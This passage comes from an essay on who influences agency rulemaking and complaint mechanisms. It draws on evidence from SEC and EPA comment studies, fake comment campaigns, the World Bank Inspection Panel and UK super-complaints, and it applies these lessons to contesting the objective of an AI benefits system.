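Their measure of success is imperfect. Carpenter and colleagues counted matching words in both the final rule and the agency's published discussion of the comments, so a bank could score points when an agency repeated its argument only to reject it. Long letters also tend to contain more citations and more phrases to match, which could exaggerate the value of skill. But when the researchers read the highest-scoring comments, they found that agencies had taken them seriously and had often changed the rule. One came from Occupy the SEC, a group that grew out of the Occupy Wall Street protests. The group asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to extend restrictions on banks' investments to those of their top employees, and the SEC did so. Skilled commenters can evidently succeed without great wealth, though most groups have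 to pay for that skill.

Wealth also gives some businesses an advantage over others. Congress exempted small banks from a limit on debit-card fees, but the banks feared the limit would become the market price for everyone. Their association asked the Federal Reserve to make card networks keep separate rates for small banks, and the Fed declined. While writing the rule, Fed officials had met individually with Bank of America, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, but not with any small bank. Carpenter and colleagues suggest the large banks' dominance of the lobbying as one possible reason for the refusal.

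Some results point the other way. In an earlier study, from 2020, Carpenter's co-author Steven Rashin examined thousands of comments on SEC rules and found that an organisation's resources did not seem to affect its ability to secure changes. Pamela Ban and Hye Young You had concluded in 2019 that the SEC was more likely to mention organisations that put more resources into lobbying. The two findings may both be right, because an agency can mention a commenter without making the changes it wants. Maraam Dwidar, another political scientist, has found that agencies respond especially well to coalitions of varied organisations, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. That is encouraging for claimants' groups, although richer coalitions again seem to have had an advantage.

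### Agreement, influence and capture

*Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* (Chuck Downing, Gabriel Pündrich and Gabriel Voelcker, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes a study of more than 65,000 letters about 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to pick out about 395,000 answers to questions the SEC had asked, then checked whether each answer agreed with the draft and with the SEC's eventual decision. The table compares firms with retail investors, meaning ordinary people who own shares.

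| | Firms | Retail investors |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that agreed with the draft | 64 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Agreement with the draft, compared with the average letter on the same question | 7.9 points higher | 7.1 points lower |
| Agreement with the outcome, where the SEC adopted the provision | 1.2 points higher | Slightly lower |
| Agreement with the outcome, where the SEC dropped the provision | 8.8 points lower | About 7 points higher |

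The firms' letters cannot have produced the 64 per cent, because the firms wrote them after the SEC published the draft. The firms may have persuaded officials earlier, or the officials may have reached the same view independently.

How often an agency's decisions match a commenter's preferences can be a poor measure of that commenter's influence. In a hypothetical case, an agency settles 100 questions without considering firms' comments, and on 64 of them it happens to choose what the firms prefer. The firms have 64 per cent agreement but no influence. A claimants' charity comments on only ten questions, all of which the agency was going to decide against it, and changes the agency's mind on three. The charity has 30 per cent agreement, but it is the only commenter that changed any decisions.

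Capture is harder still to prove, because a researcher would need to know what the agency ought to have done. An agency that sides with banks about how card payments work may have done so because the banks were right. Downing and colleagues say that their findings do not prove capture, since the SEC has to protect investors, help companies raise money and keep markets open, and these aims often conflict. Anyone trying to measure capture in a dispute over an AI system's objective would have the same difficulty, because the parties disagree about what the system is for.

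Retail investors' views matched the outcome mainly when the SEC abandoned a proposal or part of one, which is relevant to anyone who wants to change an objective. Downing and colleagues think this is because rewriting a proposal is slow and legally risky, so officials who face strong opposition often find it easier to drop the provision. There could be other explanations. For example, a new chairman might shelve a predecessor's proposals for political reasons, and retail investors who had opposed them would seem to have won.

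In *Comments that Count*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to cause and effect by studying 25 SEC rules on how companies are run. They traced each important change to the letters the SEC cited when explaining it. Of the letters from listed companies, 96 per cent favoured more freedom for managers, compared with 8.4 per cent of those from individuals. The companies' letters also led to more changes in their favour than letters from academics did. When the SEC made a change that favoured managers and cited a company's letter asking for it, that company's shares fell by an average of 0.7 per cent relative to the market over three days. Shares in companies that had asked for such changes but were not cited rose by about the same amount. Managers who wrote on a company's behalf seem to have won changes that its shareholders did not want.

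The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* raises the possibility that agencies "over-propose", publishing a harsher draft than they want so that they can appear to listen when they soften it. Du and colleagues reply that investors would have expected a planned softening, so share prices would not have moved when it came. This answer works only for concessions that investors could predict. If the SEC had privately planned a concession that surprised them, prices would have moved regardless of what commenters wrote.

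The power to sue probably explains part of the companies' success. Federal judges struck down SEC rules after industry challenges in 2011, 2023 and 2024, so officials have good reason to take particular care over letters from anyone who might sue next. *SEC Rulemaking* (Pritchard, Guseva and colleagues, 2025) studied 84,826 comments and 5,700 records of meetings from 512 SEC proposals. The more meetings outsiders had with the SEC, the less likely it was to adopt the rule and the more likely someone was to challenge it in court, though people may ask for more meetings when they already strongly oppose a proposal. Comments from academics, who have expertise but rarely sue, had no measurable effect at any stage.

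If officials listen most carefully to people who can take them to court, the rules on standing affect the comment period too. A company that a rule restricts can nearly always sue over it. Under *Lujan*, people who want the government to restrict somebody else have a much harder time establishing standing, so an agency that ignores their comments runs less risk of a lawsuit.

### Before the draft and after the final rule

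Commenters see a proposal only after officials have worked on it for months or years. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) used Environmental Protection Agency records to count the agency's contacts with outsiders over 90 rules on toxic air pollution. The agency averaged 178 contacts per rule before publishing a draft. About 170 were with industry, 9 with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups.

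About half of industry's contacts were answers to the agency's requests for information, which the agency needed because only the factories knew how their equipment worked. Excluding those answers, industry still had 84 contacts per rule, 120 times as many as public interest groups. Some companies did more than answer questions. One official told the researcher Cary Coglianese about spending nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and giving it to the agency before the agency had really started its own work.

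The comment period did little to restore the balance. Industry sent 81 per cent of the comments, an average of 35 per rule, while public interest groups averaged 2.4 and commented on fewer than half of the rules. The agency typically discussed 22 significant issues from the comments and changed the rule in response to 13. Of the significant changes, 83 per cent weakened the rule. Wagner and colleagues could not reliably tell large changes from small ones, and the students who classified them often disagreed about which changes favoured public interest groups. The direction of the changes is clear enough, but the figures don't show how much protection the public lost.

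Objections to a rule's basic approach, such as the one the underpaid claimants would raise, are likely to fare worst. If an agency accepts one, the final rule may differ so much from the draft that the law requires a new proposal and another round of comments. Wagner and colleagues suggest that officials may find it quicker to refuse and risk a lawsuit. Companies that have already discussed the approach in private can use the comment period to bargain over details, which officials can concede without starting again.

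Lobbying continues after the comment period closes. The White House reviews important rules before agencies issue them. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 of these reviews and found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Lawsuits bring another round of bargaining. When the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule on wood preservatives, 267 people and groups commented, but only three groups took part in the court case that followed. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won concessions through their comments, then lost some of them because they were absent from the negotiations.

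Officials can resist this pressure. Rachel Augustine Potter, whose work the Niskanen Center also discusses, found that agencies facing lobbyists write complicated proposals and allow little time for comment. Those tactics would also shut out a claimants' charity with one policy officer.

### A million letters

Campaigners who cannot match an industry's lawyers often try to submit more comments than the industry does. Comments on the government's main website averaged about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, according to Marcum and Paine. A few proposals attracted most of them.

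Researchers at George Washington University studied about 1,000 mass comment campaigns directed at 21 environmental rules between 2012 and 2016. The average campaign letter was 223 words long, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The Environmental Protection Agency acknowledged 81 per cent of the campaigns, about the same share as for organisations' own comments. But on average it referred to each organisation's comment 14 times and to each campaign only three times. The final rules matched 42 per cent of the organisations' requests and 26 per cent of the campaigns' requests.

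That comparison may be unfair to the campaigns. In *Chapter 3 Policy Influence*, part of a longer study of public pressure, Judge-Lord points out that the same organisation often produces both kinds of comment. The Sierra Club's lawyers write a detailed submission while its digital team collects signatures for a short letter to give the submission more political weight. Judge-Lord therefore studied whole coalitions, and found little evidence that they did better when they mobilised more people. They did better when more members of Congress wrote in support. Mass campaigns make legislators more likely to get involved, but legislators side more often with coalitions led by business than with the public interest groups that run most of the campaigns.

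Campaigns could still be useful despite this. If public interest groups mostly call on their supporters when they expect to lose, their campaigns will have a poor record even if each one slightly improves their chances. Judge-Lord's *Chapter 5 Conclusion* notes that campaigns with private sponsors are more often associated with success, but that these sponsors tend to campaign only when they expect it to help.

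The comment totals on Regulations.gov have been unreliable. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment could state that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the website added that number to its count. Marcum and Haddad tested this on a proposal about public land and raised its count from 310 to more than a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). A maintenance order for one Airbus model still shows 656,575 comments received, of which the aviation regulator has posted four. Journalists reported about 500,000 comments on a White House proposal to change federal grant rules when the website had posted 164,654.

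### Forged letters and artificial ones

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its *net neutrality* rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that sent 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, using real people's names without their consent. A college student who opposed repeal had sent 7.7 million comments under invented names.

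The commission repealed the rules. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the decision but ordered the commission to reconsider the effect on public safety, because it had not properly answered concerns that officials from Santa Clara County and others had raised. A few detailed comments from people responsible for emergency services had affected the court's ruling in a way that 22 million comments had not. But they led to little more than an answer, because the commission considered the point in 2020 and kept the repeal.

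Other letters are genuine only in the sense that the signatory agreed to them. In 2019 the SEC's chairman cited letters from ordinary investors in support of new limits on shareholder voting. One signatory said a public-affairs firm had contacted her out of the blue, written the letter and used her name with her permission, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC Chairman Cites Fishy Letters in Support of Policy Change* (2019). Companies can also speak through charities. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2025), in *Hall of Mirrors*, examined federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016 and found that nonprofits became more likely to comment on a rule that concerned a company soon after receiving money from it. Their comments also resembled the company's own more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. The grants were legal but hard to trace, so officials could have mistaken the nonprofits' comments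 for independent support. A rule that gave representative organisations standing to contest AI objectives would have the same weakness unless it required them to disclose their funders.

Language models have made it easy to write a million different letters instead of copying one. In 2019, a student named Max Weiss showed that even an early model could write convincing comments. He sent about 1,000 computer-written comments on Idaho's Medicaid plans to a federal website, where they made up more than half of all comments on the plans, and then told the government to remove them. People he asked to identify the artificial comments did no better than chance. Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of AI-written comments since then, and one would be hard to make.

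The same tools could help people who have a good argument but no lawyer. If Carpenter and colleagues are right that wealth brings influence mostly by buying skill, making that skill cheaper should narrow the gap. I don't expect the gap to close, because companies have the tools too and can still pay for original data, private meetings and lawsuits.

Agencies can use AI to read the comments they receive. Downing and colleagues have shown that a model can sort hundreds of thousands of separate answers, which no team of officials could do by hand. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked for views on how agencies process comments. A summary of 50,000 letters may leave out an unusual objection, such as the only letter that mentions underpayments. The law requires the agency to consider significant comments, but the letter's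 writer would find it hard to prove that no official had seen it.

Some agencies now also use AI to write rules. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) presents law professor Bridget Dooling's argument that this leaves challengers with too little information, because agencies do not disclose which rules they drafted with AI and readers cannot tell from the text. Former officials have warned that courts may overturn such rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

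### If an AI system's objective were a proposed rule

Most AI objectives never go through notice and comment. The 1946 act exempts rules about benefits, grants and contracts, unless another law or the agency's own policy requires the procedure. In 2025 the federal health department withdrew its 1971 promise to follow the procedure for such rules. An agency may also argue that a scoring model is a matter of internal procedure, which the act exempts. Private employers have no duty to follow notice and comment.

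State law can be stricter. In 2018 an Arkansas judge barred the state from using an algorithm that set disabled people's hours of home care, because officials had not given the public the notice that the state's rulemaking law required. The claimants did not have to prove that the algorithm measured the wrong thing. But the ruling left the state free to adopt a similar algorithm after asking for comments, and the state introduced a different assessment tool the following year.

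The figures on industry's dominance do not transfer directly to AI. Companies had so many contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency partly because they held facts that it needed. In a dispute over a benefits model, the vendor knows how the software works, but claimants also hold necessary facts, such as which payments never arrived. A private hiring screen differs even more, since the employer has no public mission to capture and is both the decision maker and the best-organised interest.

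A law on AI also wouldn't have to copy the rule that makes agencies reluctant to reconsider their basic approach. Rewriting a regulation can take another year of procedure, but Obermeyer and colleagues compared several objectives for the hospital algorithm by retraining models on the same records with a different label for each. A benefits agency could publish results for two or three labels with its first proposal, so that people could argue for any of them without making the agency restart the process.

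The timing problem does apply here. If the agency invites comments after a vendor has built the model, the vendor will already have talked privately with the agency, as industry did over air pollution, and claimants will be discussing the threshold. Publishing a record of those conversations would at least let outsiders see who suggested the objective. Form letters from thousands of claimants would probably count for as little as other mass campaigns do.

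The retail investors' experience is the most discouraging precedent for people whom a system overlooks. Ordinary commenters at the SEC seem most able to get the agency to abandon something, which is what opponents of Smart Check wanted from Amsterdam. The underpaid claimants instead want their benefits agency to start doing something. If enough angry letters persuaded it to drop the overpayment model, honest claimants would face fewer needless checks, but the underpaid would still be waiting for their money.

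## How could a rule on standing be built?

The underpaid claimants need someone with the authority to ask why the benefits agency isn't looking for them. To provide that, a legislator would have to decide who may bring a challenge, on what grounds, when and before whom. The legislator would also have to decide how the agency must reply and whether anyone can switch the system off. Many of the possible answers have been tried in complaint systems in other fields, some for more than 30 years.

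### Any two villagers, or a designated charity

The World Bank lends governments money for projects such as roads and dams. In 1993 its board created the Inspection Panel, whose three members investigate complaints that the Bank broke its own policies and that people suffered as a result. Any two people with a shared concern can file a complaint if they are in the country where the project is and believe it has harmed them or is likely to. Under the Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025), they can write in their own language, keep their names confidential and leave it to the Panel to work out which policies apply.

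The Panel has not received the flood of complaints that opponents of wide standing might predict. It had received 186 by May 2026, or about six a year, according to *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (Inter Press Service, 2026), by two law professors involved in the Panel's creation. It investigated 34 of the first 120. The low numbers do not prove that few people had grievances, since borrowers have no duty to tell anyone that the Panel exists. A task force advising the Bank's board also found, in its *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), that the Panel's admission rules were more complex and restrictive than those of comparable banks.

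More than two dozen development institutions have since set up similar bodies. *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025), by Accountability Counsel, a group that supports complainants, examined all 2,270 complaints filed with 16 of these bodies up to 2022. Of the closed complaints, 15 per cent led to a commitment from the bank or its client, and 10 per cent led to one that was carried out. Among complaints that met the admission rules, the figures were 46 and 31 per cent. Accountability Console's *Charting the path of every single complaint* also found that most complaints ended without a result, but that those reaching a full investigation were very likely to produce a finding against the bank. Simpler admission rules would therefore help complainants most, although some of the rejected complaints were no doubt weak.

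Complaints also seem to do better when an organisation helps with them. Accountability Counsel (2016) reported that in South and East Asia, 52 per cent of complaints with such help achieved results, compared with 16 per cent of those that communities filed alone. In Europe and Central Asia the gap was smaller, at 34 per cent against 21 per cent. Organisations may pick the stronger cases, which would make their help look more effective than it is.

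In Britain, only organisations can bring one kind of challenge, the *super-complaint*. It asks a regulator to deal with a problem that affects many people, and the regulator must reply. A super-complaint about a market can come only from a body that a minister has designated as representing consumers, as the government's *What are super-complaints?* explains. A separate scheme for policing opened in November 2018 with 16 designated organisations, according to *Police super-complaints*. Individuals can't use it, and the rules bar trade unions from designation.

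Designated bodies don't have to find a victim willing to go public, and regulators deal with a few well-researched complaints instead of thousands of letters. But the minister who designates the bodies may also be responsible for the policy under challenge. A minister who disliked criticism of the benefits agency could leave its best-informed critic off the list, much as Amsterdam's rules kept former members of its Participation Council off the new one. The police scheme partly remedies this, because designated bodies are told to work with other groups and, where appropriate, complain on their behalf.

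### Paying for the challenge

California has for decades paid outsiders to challenge utilities' rates. Members of the public and consumer groups can take part when the state's utilities commission sets rates, and can recover their costs if they made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. The largest recipient is The Utility Reform Network (TURN), which has 12 lawyers and five analysts and works on about 100 cases a year. Sforza, in the OC Register, reported that TURN asked for $26.4 million between 2020 and early 2024 and received $24.8 million, or 94 per cent. TURN says it saved customers hundreds of millions of dollars over that time.

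Payment can come more than two years after a case opens. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2026) awarded TURN its full claim of $289,380 in May 2026 for work on a case that had opened in January 2024. An established group can wait that long, but a new association of benefit claimants probably couldn't.

A similar scheme for insurance shows how one group can dominate. Under a law that California's voters passed in 1988, any person may intervene when an insurer asks to raise its rates. In 2025 one organisation, Consumer Watchdog, received 96.78 per cent of the fees paid to intervenors, about $1.43 million (Araullo, *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*). The only other recipient got $47,500. Consumer Watchdog's founder wrote the 1988 law. Insurers pay the fees and may pass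 them on to customers (PropertyCasualty360, 2026), so policyholders may be paying for a representative they did not choose. The state's insurance commissioner has proposed spreading the money more widely (Insurance Journal, 2026).

None of this proves that Consumer Watchdog neglects policyholders, and the insurers who complain about it would benefit from weaker opposition. But a group that depends on fees has a reason to prefer cases that pay. If a law on AI rewarded challengers only for winning, they might avoid unfamiliar arguments about objectives and bring safe ones about missing paperwork.

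Canada agrees funding in advance for people who take part in its reviews of major projects, and they keep it whether or not they win. The idea dates from the 1970s, when Judge Thomas Berger led an inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley. The inquiry gave Indigenous, environmental and other groups about C$1.8 million, which let them hire their own experts. In 1977 Berger recommended building no pipeline there for ten years so that the government could first settle Indigenous land claims, and the gas pipeline was never built. The groups affected whether the project went ahead, which commenters on American impact statements rarely seem to do. Today Canada usually covers only part of participants' costs, and the agency that runs the reviews also hands out the money.

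Skill seems to explain much of wealthy groups' success in American rulemaking, so paying for experts could help claimants more than inviting them to send more letters.

### What the challenger has to prove

A complaint to the Inspection Panel must describe a harm and connect it to the Bank's failure to follow its own policies. This requirement works much better for someone who objects to a proxy, because she can hold the institution to its own policies, than for people whom a measure leaves out. Campaigners complained to the Panel that a census in Ecuador had undercounted LGBTI+ people and so weakened their case for political representation and social protection. The Panel did not consider this a direct harm, a view that the Bank Information Center's *Statement on the Inspection Panel's Recommendation* called a "watered-down interpretation" of the rules.

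Underpaid claimants would face the same problem, because the agency's model did not cause the underpayments. A law could avoid this by defining harm to include missing out on something that another reasonable objective would have provided. Goodin's version of the all-affected principle also counts people who miss out in this way.

Super-complaints about markets have broader grounds. The complainant has to argue that some feature of a market appears to be significantly harming consumers, but does not have to show that anyone broke the law. In September 2018 the charity Citizens Advice used this procedure to complain that companies in five markets, including home insurance, charged loyal customers about £4 billion a year more than new ones. Some insurers were using models to find customers likely to renew whatever the price, and charging them more.

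The competition regulator agreed in December 2018 that there was a problem. From January 2022 the financial regulator banned home and motor insurers from charging customers more at renewal than they would charge an equivalent new customer. Insurers may still use models to predict how likely someone is to claim, but they may no longer charge customers more at renewal for being unlikely to leave. The ban changed which objectives insurers could give their software, which the lawsuits in Idaho and Houston did not do. It was not due to Citizens Advice alone, because the financial regulator was already examining insurance prices.

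The government has since extended the procedure to online safety. Its 2025 paper *Super-complaints eligible entity criteria and procedural requirements* set out which organisations may complain to Ofcom, the communications regulator. A children's charity might use the procedure to object to what a platform's recommender promotes.

Keller (2022), in *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making*, wants public interest groups to challenge the laws, technical standards and commercial practices behind an AI system without waiting for the system to make a harmful decision about one person. To support these groups, Keller proposes rights to know that a system exists, to have it explained and to contest it, along with wider rights to sue over harm from AI.

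Keller accepts that this would slow the introduction of AI and that few groups could afford it. Groups need a case with clear facts and a good chance of winning, and often have to crowdfund it, so they could pass over a serious harm because it would make a poor test case. Governments can also complain that such groups appointed themselves and sometimes work with law firms seeking a profit. Designation would answer the complaint about self-appointment but would give ministers more control.

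### When a challenge can begin

People can complain to the Inspection Panel from the time the Bank starts considering a project until 15 months after the loan closes. They can therefore object to a plan and later return with evidence of its effects. A second complaint about the same matter needs new evidence or circumstances.

Complainants must first make sure that the Bank's managers know of the problem. A similar requirement leads the Asian Development Bank's complaints body to reject a significant number of cases, according to Accountability Counsel's *ADB AM Outcomes Analysis* (2024). A law on AI could instead make the reviewing body forward each complaint to the deployer, so that nobody would lose a case by writing to the wrong office.

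Canada's federal government already has rules on when to examine an AI system. Since 2020, departments have had to complete an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* before using new software that makes or supports administrative decisions. The department answers roughly 100 questions, including why it wants to automate and whether it considered alternatives. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels require more safeguards, such as expert review and human involvement. The department must publish the results and update them when the system's functions or scope change. If the benefits agency began to predict underpayments as well as overpayments, it would have to revise its assessment, but it could probably adopt a new success metric for the same software without a revision.

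Canada has shown that a government can make officials record and publish a system's purpose. The immigration department has published an assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications and approves the eligibility of routine ones. But in April 2024, when researchers at Western University counted 303 automated tools in the federal government, departments had published only 18 assessments. The gap overstates the number of missing assessments, because the rule requiring them does not cover most older systems or tools that play no part in decisions about people. In late 2025 the government published a register of more than 400 AI systems, which at least gives outsiders a list of systems to ask about.

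Departments also score themselves. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for reducing risk gets 15 per cent taken off its risk score, which can move the system to a lower level with lighter duties. Outsiders have no right to comment on the answers before launch or to have them reconsidered. A claimant who read that the benefits agency had chosen its model to "protect public funds" could complain to her member of parliament, but she could have done that without the assessment.

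The AI Now Institute proposed a stronger version for American agencies in 2018. Each agency would publish an assessment, give outside researchers access to the system and invite public comments, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, designed a process in 2022 for developers who wanted to train AI on National Health Service scans. Patients would discuss each proposed use at a workshop, and a committee would then decide whether to release the data. Developers would have some reason to listen to the patients, because ignoring them would risk getting no scans. The benefits agency already has its data, so it would have a similar reason to listen to a claimants' workshop only if the law made it wait for approval.

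### Who hears the case

A body that hears challenges needs protection from the institution it judges. The World Bank Group's private lending arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), had its own watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman. In 2022 Cambodian borrowers complained about six small-loan companies that the IFC had financed. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026), the 18 complainants described losing land and going hungry, and some families had taken children out of school to help repay debts. In October 2025 the watchdog found that the IFC had not properly assessed the risks to vulnerable borrowers.

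IFC managers answered that their main social and environmental rules covered how borrowers used their loans, while separate principles covered how lenders made and collected them. The watchdog disagreed. In June 2026 the IFC's board sided with the managers and declared that they had broken no policy. It suspended similar cases about small loans and barred new ones, but approved a special plan to help the complainants.

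Two advocates for complainants wrote in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, "Efficiency" is Code for "Weak Accountability"* (2026) that the board had never before overruled the watchdog in this way, and that the watchdog's head resigned as a result. IFC (2026) confirmed the resignation but gave no reason. The managers' reading of their rules may have been defensible, but after losing a case, the board changed what people could complain about. A benefits agency could do the same if its own board had the final word on whether a challenge to a success metric was admissible.

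The same month, the World Bank (2026) announced that the group would merge the Inspection Panel, a mediation service and the IFC's watchdog into a single body, without weakening existing protections. In *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), the Bretton Woods Project was sceptical because nobody had yet written the new body's rules. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (2026) reported in November that the boards had appointed Woochong Um to lead the new body.

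Judges and regulators are reluctant to say what a public body should aim for, so some governments put such questions to citizens chosen by lot. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 such citizens has picked topics for larger citizens' assemblies since 2019. Anyone who collects 100 signatures can propose a topic. The regional parliament must discuss an assembly's recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them. An underpaid claimant who collected the signatures could in principle get an assembly to consider the issue, though the council might choose another topic.

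Citizens' panels have also considered what AI should aim for. In 2019, two British juries of 18 people each compared more accurate systems with ones that could explain their results. They mostly preferred accuracy in medicine but gave more weight to explanation in hiring and criminal justice. The jurors could see that different uses call for different objectives without knowing how to build a model, which partly answers Huang and Grote's doubts about the public's competence.

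Such panels are expensive, and politicians can ignore them. France spent more than €5 million on a climate convention of 150 citizens, which made 149 proposals in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter" but immediately rejected three, and his government weakened others. The members graded the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

A random panel can also miss the people with the strongest grounds for a challenge. If the benefits agency chose 25 claimants at random, and 5 per cent of all claimants were underpaid, the panel would have a 28 per cent chance of including no underpaid claimants. Any underpaid claimants it did include might not know they were underpaid. The panel would be better suited to judging challenges brought by other people than to replacing those challenges.

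### Deadlines, remedies and the power to stop a system

A body that receives a super-complaint must reply. The financial regulator, for instance, must publish a response within 90 days, saying whether it will act and why. The police scheme sets no deadline for a final answer, but it requires regular progress reports. Its first super-complaint, about police passing victims' details to immigration officials, took two years.

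A quick reply to a complaint doesn't guarantee a quick remedy. In September 2016 the consumer group Which? complained that banks did too little for customers tricked into sending money to fraudsters. The payments regulator replied within three months, but banks didn't have to reimburse most victims until October 2024, after Parliament had changed the law.

The Inspection Panel's process starts with short deadlines. The Panel has 15 working days to register a complaint, the Bank's managers have 21 to respond, and the Panel has 21 more to recommend whether to investigate, for a total of about 11 weeks. The Panel then needs the board's approval to investigate. Afterward it can report what went wrong, but it has no mandate to recommend a remedy, so the Bank's managers propose one. The Panel's findings have often prompted action, as in a Ugandan road project that had put women and children at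 risk. Still, *Accountability in action or inaction?* found that banks routinely delayed, weakened or cancelled their commitments to complainants.

A body that reviews AI objectives would need more power than this, at least enough to make the deployer test an alternative and publish the results. It would be safer to let the body suspend a system only after a preliminary finding of serious harm than to make suspension automatic. If every complaint stopped the benefits agency's system for 90 days, a rival vendor could keep it off for almost a whole year with four well-timed complaints. The threshold for suspension could be lower before launch, since a short delay would leave claimants no worse off than they already were.

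### Three rules applied to the benefits agency

Suppose a new law lets an independent tribunal review the benefits agency's success metric, which is the amount of money recovered. A challenger must argue that the metric does not serve the agency's stated purpose of paying everyone the right amount. The tribunal can order the agency to count the overpayments and underpayments it corrects instead. All the figures in this comparison are assumptions.

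If the tribunal ordered a new model but left the metric alone, managers would have a strong reason to go back to the old one. Suppose 500 people are overpaid and 500 underpaid, each by £500. A perfect search for overpayments alone would recover £250,000, while a perfect search for both kinds of error would also pay out £250,000 in arrears, so managers would appear to have achieved nothing.

Assume the tribunal takes 3 months to decide whether to investigate and another 6 to investigate. The agency then takes 3 months to retrain and test its model. That makes 12 months from filing to result, which is faster than the Cambodian case. The three rules differ in how long it takes someone to file.

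| | Anyone may challenge | Only people with a material stake | A designated organisation plus affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could get underpayments counted | A researcher, a charity or any claimant | A claimant who can prove she was underpaid | A welfare charity with 2 or 50 underpaid claimants |
| Assumed time before filing | 1 month | 2 years | 2 weeks or 1 year |
| Total time to a new metric | 13 months | 3 years | About a year, or 2 years |
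| Main abuse | A rival swamps the tribunal | A rival qualifies easily, while the agency buys off claimants | The vendor funds a friendly organisation |

Under the rule that lets anyone challenge an objective, a researcher or a competing vendor could file as soon as the agency published its metric. If the tribunal can investigate ten cases a year and the competitor files 20 complaints first, the researcher waits an extra two years, and the total time rises from 13 months to 37. The tribunal could prevent most of this delay by hearing complaints with the same argument together. A competitor's complaint may also be correct, and rejecting it because of who filed it would leave claimants worse off.

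The material-stake rule works badly for the underpaid, although it sounds fairer. If 2 per cent of them, or ten people, discover the mistake by themselves each year, and one in 20 of those challenges the metric after receiving her arrears, the tribunal could expect one challenge every two years. If the rule required a continuing loss, the agency could end each case by paying the claimant £500. But a vendor that had lost the contract could prove its financial stake with a single letter.

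Under the rule that combines an organisation with affected people, the number of people required would strongly affect which organisations could complain. One claimant in 20 is underpaid, so a charity would have to check about 40 people's payments to find two cases and about 1,000 to find 50. At an assumed £30 a check and 20 checks a week, finding two cases would take two weeks and cost £1,200, while finding 50 would take nearly a year and cost £30,000. A legislator might require 50 people as evidence that a complaint had real support, without noticing that this would exclude nearly every small charity.

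The law could instead count as affected everyone the agency scores, even if they couldn't prove a loss. The charity could then collect 50 signatures at an advice centre in a few days. A company could also collect signatures more easily, but its challenge would still have to succeed on its merits.

The vendor that already has the contract could exploit any of these rules by arranging a weak challenge. It might secretly fund an organisation to file a badly argued complaint against the metric, wait for the tribunal to reject it, and then object to any later complaint as a repeat. The Inspection Panel's requirement of new evidence could help the vendor block later complaints if a tribunal copied it carelessly. Under the material-stake rule, the vendor would need to recruit a willing claimant. Challengers should have to disclose who funds them, and a rejection should bind only those who brought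 the case, unless the tribunal had fully examined the same argument.

Funding would help the charity, though it could easily cost more than the case seems to be worth. An award the size of TURN's would use up most of the £250,000 that claimants stood to gain in the first year, but they would gain the same amount every year afterwards.

The agency could spare everyone much of this work by checking some claims at random, as France's family benefits fund already does to build its model. If it checked 400 and found 20 underpaid, it could estimate with 95 per cent confidence that between about 3 and 7 per cent of all claims were underpaid. Publishing that estimate would let a charity bring a case without first finding the victims. However, the random checks would use 400 of the agency's 1,000 checks that year, and managers still judged on money recovered would not volunteer to do them.
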